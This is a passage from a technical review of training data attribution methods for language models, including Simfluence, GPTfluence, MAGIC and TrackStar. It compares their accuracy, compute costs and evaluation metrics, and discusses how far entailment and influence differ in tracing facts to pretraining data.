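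Each setting had 32 runs with batches of four. A COPA or RTE run made four passes over 64 examples drawn at random from a pool of 100, and a Winogrande run made one and a half passes over 1,024 examples drawn from a pool of 1,536. Twenty runs were used to fit the simulator, two to choose the penalty, and ten to test it. On average, each COPA or RTE example therefore appeared about 51 times in the fitting data, and each Winogrande example about 20 times.

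Tenney and his co-authors reported the mean squared error of the predicted loss over all steps and the rank correlation between predicted and true final losses. The correlation is 1 if the simulator puts the test queries in the right order. They compared Simfluence with TracIn-CP only under IA3, where the gradients are small enough to store. They rescaled TracIn-CP's predictions to fit the true losses, which gave it an unfair advantage.

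| Simulator (T0 with IA3) | COPA, error | COPA, rank correlation | RTE, error | RTE, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-CP, 10 checkpoints | 5.873 | 0.448 | 3.317 | 0.040 |
| TracIn-CP, all steps | 5.792 | 0.469 | 3.733 | 0.034 |
| Additive | 2.506 | 0.786 | 3.096 | 0.543 |
| Multiplicative | 1.557 | 0.763 | 5.818 | 0.599 |
| Linear | 1.503 | 0.886 | 0.819 | 0.887 |

Simfluence-Linear clearly performs best, but on COPA the additive simulator accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over TracIn-CP on both measures. The additive simulator assumes additivity, as TracIn-CP does, but uses observed losses instead of estimates from gradients. So on this task the gradient approximation caused more of TracIn-CP's error than the additivity assumption did. On RTE the additive simulator barely reduced the error, and most of the reduction came from combining the two kinds of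 term.

Results were weaker when training updated the whole model. The last column gives the linear simulator's squared error and its standard deviation over the ten test runs.

| Full-model tuning | Additive, rank correlation | Multiplicative, rank correlation | Linear, rank correlation | Linear, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, T0 | 0.278 | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.272 ± 0.425 |
| RTE, T0 | 0.451 | 0.609 | 0.813 | 6.709 ± 14.756 |
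| COPA, T5-LMA | 0.368 | 0.672 | 0.565 | 0.175 ± 0.113 |
| RTE, T5-LMA | 0.122 | 0.086 | 0.399 | 2.290 ± 2.575 |
| Winogrande, T5-LMA | 0.256 | 0.339 | 0.383 | 0.910 ± 0.104 |

With T5-LMA, the linear simulator's rank correlation is only 0.383 to 0.565, and the multiplicative version beats it on COPA. The standard deviation on RTE with T0 is more than twice the mean, so a few simulations must have gone badly wrong, possibly because the simulator bases each prediction on the previous one, which lets errors compound.

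A high rank correlation is also easier to get than it looks, because the metric compares different queries within one run. Some queries are harder than others whatever the model trains on, so a simulator could score well by learning only each query's usual final loss. Guu and colleagues report no baseline that does this. They drew their test curricula at random from the same pool as the past ones, so they didn't test the interventions that motivated the simulator, such as removing a chosen group or repeating one example ten times.

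Once fitted, the simulator runs in milliseconds and needs no access to gradients or parameters. Fitting it takes more compute. For $n$ training examples and $m$ queries, the additive version needs about $2nm$ loss evaluations, while TracIn-CP with $C$ checkpoints needs $(n+m)C$ gradients, each taking about as much compute as two loss evaluations. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the two methods take equal compute at $m \approx C$, so with ten checkpoints TracIn-CP takes less for more than about ten queries. The linear version takes twice as much compute as the additive one. These estimates exclude the training runs, which are the main obstacle for pretraining.

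### Unseen examples: GPTfluence

Simfluence-Linear learns two parameters for every pair of training example and query, so a thousand examples and a thousand queries would require two million parameters. It also has no data for estimating the parameters of an example missing from the past runs, so the penalty sets both to zero. With one example per batch, the simulator would then predict that training on that example reduces the query's loss to zero.

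Guu and colleagues suggested computing the parameters from the text of the two examples instead. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2024) built such a simulator, GPTfluence, in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*. A frozen, pretrained text encoder turns each example into vectors. GPTfluence then applies learned projections to the training example's and the query's vectors and takes inner products of the results to get $A_i$ and $B_i$.

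They collected over 350 training runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When they instruction-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on a mixture of tasks, GPTfluence had an average squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.537 for Simfluence. Its rank correlation was 0.900, compared with 0.737 for Simfluence. When they fine-tuned a smaller model on one task at a time, the rank correlations were practically equal, at 0.933 for GPTfluence and 0.931 for Simfluence.

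GPTfluence generalizes only partly to new data. In fine-tuning on RTE, its rank correlation was 0.913 with unseen training examples but −0.024 with unseen queries. In instruction tuning, it failed on RTE even with unseen training examples, with a rank correlation of −0.082. The 0.913 is suspicious because familiar training examples gave a lower rank correlation (0.746), even though their squared error was about ten times lower (0.036 instead of 0.346). The runs may not be strictly comparable, but this is what one would expect if the rank correlation mostly reflects knowledge of the queries.

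GPTfluence predicted loss well but wasn't good at finding mislabeled training examples. Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a sentiment dataset and ranked each example by its simulated influence on itself. Checking examples in that order found wrong labels at about the same rate as checking them in random order.

### Training order from a single run

Other researchers have studied training order without repeated runs, by following gradients through one run. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate what would happen if training skipped an example at one particular step and otherwise continued with the same batches. Two copies of a text can then have different scores, while influence functions always score them the same. If example $z$ was in the batch at step $s$, the query's loss at the end of training would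 rise by about

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta_k H_k\big)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $k$. Each factor in the product accounts for what one later step does to the remaining effect of $z$. If every later step removed 10% of it, about 35% would be left after ten steps. Later examples similar to $z$ wear its effect down the most, so the formula accounts for redundancy. Simfluence-Linear has a similar structure, since it multiplies any difference in loss by $\alpha$ at every later step. But it has to learn $\alpha$ from many runs, whereas Wang and colleagues compute their factors from gradients saved during one.

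This makes the method usable for pretraining, at least on a small scale. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text corpus, examples from a brief period at the start of training strongly influenced the final model. Influence then stayed low for a long stretch and gradually rose toward the end. Selecting training data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. The method treats the optimizer as plain gradient descent even when it is Adam. Wang and colleagues checked its scores against real retraining only on a small digit-recognition network.

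*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids such approximations. It fixes the random seed and the order of the data, gives each training example a weight of 1, and differentiates the query's final loss with respect to those weights through the entire run. To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom remove random subsets of the data, retrain, and correlate predicted with actual losses for each query. This test is more demanding than Simfluence's rank correlation because the query stays the same and only the data changes. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

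MAGIC nevertheless predicts the effect of removing a set of training examples by adding up their separate effects. Its success means that additivity can be a very good approximation for small random removals. It is weaker evidence about redundant data. If twenty pages state a fact, a random 1% removal has less than a 2% chance of hitting even two of them, so the test almost never removes all the evidence for a fact. The predictions also became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), makes the related point that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one may not hold for another.

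For every query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute needed for large sets of queries by differentiating weighted combinations of them and reconstructing the individual scores. With 50 backward passes for 500 queries, they kept only 37% of MAGIC's correlation on an image task and 39% on a language task.

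These methods summarize an example's effect on the final model in one number, which can hide changes during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. They find such shifts in a toy model and in language models. Simfluence-Linear lets influence change sign as the loss falls, but it keeps $A_i$ and $B_i$ fixed for the whole run, so it would miss a change in influence that happens while the query's loss stays the same.

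### Interactions between examples

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct influence functions for redundancy directly. For each of the $N$ training examples, let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ be the shift in parameters that influence functions associate with it, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these shifts over a group $S$. Their estimate of how adding the group changes the query's loss is

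$$-\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(q)^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_q\,u_S$$

The first term is the ordinary additive estimate. The second term uses $H_q$, the Hessian of the query's loss, and contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group.

Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, the query's loss is $x^2/2$, and $x$ is now 1. Two identical examples would each move $x$ down by 0.4. By the additive estimate, each lowers the loss by 0.4, for a total of 0.8, more than the whole loss of 0.5. With the second term, one example lowers the loss by 0.32 and both together lower it by 0.48, so the second example adds only 0.16. These figures are exact for this loss. Examples that push the parameters in opposing directions can lower the loss more together than the sum of their separate effects.

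Heo and colleagues tested the formula on groups of similar examples, where redundancy is most likely. Compared with additive influence functions, it raised the rank correlation with real retraining in all six of their settings, by up to 0.67. They then used it to choose about 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average score over seven tasks was 66.85, compared with 63.00 for random selection and 57.31 for additive influence functions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, additive selection, which picks the examples with the best individual scores, scored only 19.35, compared with 46.75 for random selection. Their method scored 52.69 there, lower than the 58.44 achieved by choosing examples similar to the task.

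This is stronger evidence against additivity than the Simfluence experiments, because the two influence-based selections differed only in the interaction term. But the formula uses gradients from a single checkpoint, so unlike Simfluence, it ignores the order of training.

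## Influence at the scale of pretraining: TrackStar

BM25 may have won on real facts in the 2022 benchmark because the neural methods are bad at finding the examples a model learned from. Another possible explanation is that those examples often don't state the fact, so the benchmark marked some good answers as wrong. This second explanation depends on the distinction between entailment and influence. A passage entails a fact if it states or implies it, which a reader can judge without knowing anything about the model, whereas its influence depends on the model.

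*TRAK* gave early evidence that the examples that state a fact can differ from those that lead a model to produce it. TRAK is a gradient-based method that treats the network as roughly linear around its trained parameters, compresses each gradient with a random projection, and uses a handful of trained models. On the 2022 benchmark it had an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.77 for BM25. *TRAK* then deleted the examples that each method ranked highest, fine-tuned again, and measured how far accuracy on the queries fell. Accuracy fell by 34% without TRAK's examples, 10% without BM25's, and only 12% without the labeled sources. The paper therefore distinguished fact tracing from "behavior tracing", which looks for the examples that made the model answer as it did.

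The 12% is hard to interpret because the benchmark's model had Wikipedia in its pretraining data. It could still output a fact after every fine-tuning sentence stating that fact was removed. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by tracing facts to the pretraining data itself. They built a method that works from a single finished model, because simulators like Simfluence need many training runs.

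### How TrackStar works

TrackStar gives each example $z$ a compressed and corrected gradient $G(z)$, and scores a training example by the cosine between its vector and the query's:

$$G(z) = R^{-\frac{1}{2}}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{TrackStar}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

TrackStar starts with the gradient of the loss, which it sums over all the tokens of a training passage but only over the answer tokens of a query. The gradient covers every parameter except the token embeddings, which were the only parameters that TracIn used in 2022.

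TrackStar then divides each gradient entry by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the optimizer's running estimate of that parameter's average squared gradient. This keeps parameters that have large gradients on almost every example from dominating the dot product.

The random projection $P$ then reduces each gradient from about 8 billion numbers to 65,536, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. At four bytes per number, the full gradients of every passage in C4 would take up about 12 exabytes, while the projected ones take up 87 terabytes. Chang and colleagues can reuse the projected gradients for any later query. The projection loses some detail. Results for the two smaller models had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions, but those for the largest were still improving when the researchers ran out of memory.

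The matrix $R$ removes what the queries have in common. Every query about a country contains the words "is located in the following country:", so part of its gradient comes from the template. Without a correction for this, many of the top results just mimicked the template. $R$ is an approximation to the Hessian that records how large the projected gradients usually are in each direction, and multiplying by $R^{-\frac{1}{2}}$ shrinks the directions where they are large. TRAK estimates such a matrix from training examples. TrackStar mixes in a second one estimated from the queries:

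$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{train}}$$

Chang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the corpus, so that $R$ shrinks the roughly 1,000 directions most typical of the task.

Suppose there are only two directions, one for the template and one for the fact. The query is (20, 2). Passage A copies the template and is (10, 0), while passage B is about the fact and is (1, 2). The cosine with the query is 0.995 for A and 0.534 for B. If squared gradients are typically 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the correction divides the first entry of each vector by 10. The cosines become 0.707 for A and 0.742 for B, so B now ranks first.

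Finally, TrackStar normalizes the gradients, since differences in their size would otherwise favor long passages, and uses their dot product as the score. It scores every passage in the corpus this way, without first narrowing the candidates by text search.

### Entailment and influence on 5,415 facts

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their queries are 5,415 facts from T-REx, balanced between facts that appear rarely in C4 and facts that appear often. Each query pairs a prompt with the correct answer, whether or not the model gets it right.

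They measured entailment with MRR and recall, and influence with a new metric, the tail-patch score. They took one more training step from the final checkpoint on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. The score is the average change over each query's top ten passages and over all queries.

The first set of candidates was 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 labeled as stating each fact. The model was trained on C4 rather than on this set, so the test shows which sentences would affect the model, but not necessarily which ones did. The second set was all of C4, which has no labels, so a separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage entailed the fact. When the researchers checked 100 passages of each kind by hand, they found that this model had wrongly accepted 13% and wrongly rejected 11%.

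These are the results for the largest model. Gecko is a general-purpose text embedding model, which like BM25 ignores the model under study.

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
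| Labeled sentences | | +0.52% | | |

The text search methods are much better at finding passages that entail the fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the answer more than twice as much. They raise it even more than the sentences labeled as stating the fact. TrackStar still does fairly well at entailment for a corpus as large as C4. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of its top ten passages entailed the fact.

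TRAK's result is the most striking. In a replication of the earlier setup, with about 300 distractors per query, it had an MRR of 0.401, but on the full set of sentences this fell to 0.001. A small candidate set can therefore make a useless ranking look respectable. Chang and colleagues traced the failure largely to two choices. TRAK doesn't normalize its gradients, and it uses the gradient of the log-odds, weighting it by the model's uncertainty once per example instead of once per token. Moving the weight to the token level raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122. (Yu and colleagues later did better with log-odds than with the usual loss, but on smaller datasets.)

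They also tested TrackStar's corrections separately on the Wikipedia sentences:

| Version | MRR | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradients only | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| With normalization | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| With normalization and $V$ | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| With normalization and $R$ from training data | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| With normalization, $V$ and $R$ from training data | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| Full TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |

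As in 2022, normalization matters most. On C4 it matters even more, raising the MRR from 0.003 to 0.252 and the tail-patch score from +0.04% to +1.95%. Mixing the queries' gradients into $R$ improves the MRR by 0.07 but barely changes the tail-patch score, so it mainly favors passages that people would recognize as relevant.

### What the tail-patch score can show

The labeled sentences' low score is good evidence that stating a fact is different from influencing the model. But the tail-patch test favors TrackStar over BM25, because it measures almost exactly what a gradient dot product estimates, from the same checkpoint and with the same optimizer. TrackStar's high score shows that its estimates remain useful after heavy compression, which was far from guaranteed. It doesn't show that the model originally learned the fact from the passages TrackStar retrieves.

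The score measures what a passage would teach the finished model, and a passage that taught it the fact long ago may have little left to teach. Matlin and colleagues make a similar point about choosing data: the text that shaped a model most is not necessarily what it should train on next. The tail-patch scores on Wikipedia sentences are indeed lower for facts the model already gets right:

| Source of sentences | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
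|---|---|---|
| Labeled sentences | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

TrackStar's sentences have 2.2 times the effect of the labeled sentences for facts the model gets right, but only 1.3 times the effect for facts it gets wrong. The difference in percentage points is nearly the same in both cases. The model's prior knowledge therefore helps explain why the labeled sentences have so little effect, but it doesn't explain all of TrackStar's lead.

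A passage can also score well without teaching the fact. Text that keeps repeating "English" might make the model more likely to answer "English" to any question about a language, even when that is wrong. The tail-patch score would measure this increase but not the side effects. The score also relies on the additivity assumption that Guu and colleagues criticized, so passages that repeat one another may each score low.

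Removing passages and pretraining again would give stronger evidence, but with an 8-billion-parameter model this would have taken more compute than Chang and colleagues had. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did it in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using 67-million-parameter models and studying grammar instead of facts. They trained five models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, then used influence functions to rank the sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside all sentences that directly contain it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. One phenomenon is the choice between "themselves" and "itself" when a relative clause separates the pronoun from its subject. One influential sentence for this choice was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun but no relative clause.

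Retraining without such sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 or, for the five phenomena that had enough of them, 60,000 direct examples. The pattern matches the TrackStar results, but this test doesn't favor gradient methods. It is limited as evidence about facts, because a model can learn a grammatical rule from many kinds of sentence but needs a more specific source for a birthplace. The direct examples were also a random sample, so similar ones often remained in the training data.

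### What influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues classified TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each fact by how they relate to it. For facts that C4 mentions 100 to 1,000 times, close to 40% of the passages entail the fact, and roughly another 40% match at least part of the name of the subject or the answer. Across all facts, 62% of passages contain at least part of the answer.

Many partial matches involve names. For the query "Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa", the top passage is about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist who writes about Ethiopia. A model that knows nothing about Shumye could still guess an Ethiopian city from his first name. Such matches are more common for rarer facts. Other passages state the same type of fact about something else. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after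 Robert Gerlaw.

Some retrieved passages support the answer only through an extra inference. For the query that the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema spoke Dutch, TrackStar retrieves a passage that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages are irrelevant. The top result for Cadillac being formed in Detroit is a podcast announcement about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*. TrackStar adds up gradients over a whole passage, so long or repetitive texts can score highly by accumulating many weak similarities.

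The noise complicates the case for separating entailment from influence. A passage that doesn't entail the fact may be a real cause that BM25 would miss or a mistake by TrackStar, and the examples include both. Tail-patch scores for each type of passage would have helped to tell the two apart, but Chang and colleagues didn't report them.

They also traced the answers to 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. In 28.5% of these cases, at least one of the top ten passages entailed the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset's answer was "comedian". Most of the remaining passages were partial matches, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and common answers. Someone debugging the model would therefore usually not find a false statement to delete.

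### Larger models

TrackStar's MRR rises with model size and as pretraining proceeds, which means that passages entailing the fact rank higher. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on such passages. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that in larger models, influential passages shared the query's theme, not just its words.

TrackStar may also work better on better models, since their gradients may separate facts more cleanly. In the largest model, MRR was slightly lower for facts the model got right (0.358) than for those it got wrong (0.379), whereas one would expect the opposite if a high MRR meant that the model had learned its facts from entailing passages. Chang and colleagues suggest that saturation may explain this, but if so, MRR is an imperfect guide to what the model relies on. Influence and entailment also still differed considerably in the largest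 model they tested, which is small by 2026 standards.

### Later uses and comparisons

Later methods reduced the storage and computation that TrackStar needs. *LoRIF*, as described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), stores each projected gradient as a product of smaller matrices and extends gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters. Its most compact form keeps 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids computing a gradient for each training example. It trains one copy of the model toward an output and another away from it, then looks for training examples whose loss differs between the two. This works because the dot product of two gradients is symmetric, so if a step on a passage lowers the query's loss, a step on the query should lower the passage's loss too. But each new query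 requires another pass over the candidates, whereas TrackStar can reuse its index.

BM25 is a poor substitute for gradients, even for choosing candidates to score more carefully, judging by a comparison of 12 methods in Schoenegger and Roth (2026), *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words, and were compared on seven models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. One test was whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, with 50% accuracy expected by chance. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. The only pair of different types to pass 65% was shared words and embeddings. The study doesn't test which rankings are right, and low agreement could come from noise as well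 as from a real difference in what the methods measure.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) changed the query itself, rather than using a mixed matrix to specify what to ignore in it, as TrackStar does. They argue that using a single example as the query emphasizes its incidental wording, so they specify a general trait to trace, such as "evil" or sycophancy. They represent the trait as a direction $v$ in the model's activations $a$, and replace the gradient of the query's loss in the influence function with the gradient of $v \cdot a$.

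They fine-tuned models on datasets that were half benign examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice, then removed the most influential examples and trained again. Removing the examples Concept Influence chose reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates $v$, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds. It also did best on a real dataset of conversations. Training on the 5% it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as training on all of the data, and lowered the "evil" score from 2.3 to 0.8. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked unlike the trait, as with mistakes in school math, and gradient-based methods were more reliable in those cases.

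TrackStar has been used outside machine learning research. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, asked whether volunteers who add animal welfare material to Wikipedia influence language models. The researchers paired each of 36 sections the volunteers had edited with another section from the same article, then ranked all 72 with TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. Edited sections made up 68% of the top five results for questions about animal welfare, compared with 52% for other questions about the same companies and people.

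This shows that TrackStar matches questions about animal welfare with text about animal welfare, which BM25 would presumably do as well. The authors don't compare the two. The result also doesn't show that Llama learned anything from the edits, because the ranking covered only 72 sections rather than Llama's training data.

Their other experiments do measure effects of training. They fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 118 edited sections and 118 random chunks of Wikipedia, and traced its predictions with MAGIC. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for animal welfare questions were edited sections. Training a model on the edited sections alone also lowered its perplexity on animal welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4, meaning it predicted the text better. But the edits made up half or all of the training data in these experiments, and they are a tiny share of a real pretraining corpus.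 The controls were also about unrelated subjects, so any text about animal welfare might have had the same effect. The claim that a small editing campaign "measurably shapes" how language models treat these topics therefore goes well beyond the evidence.
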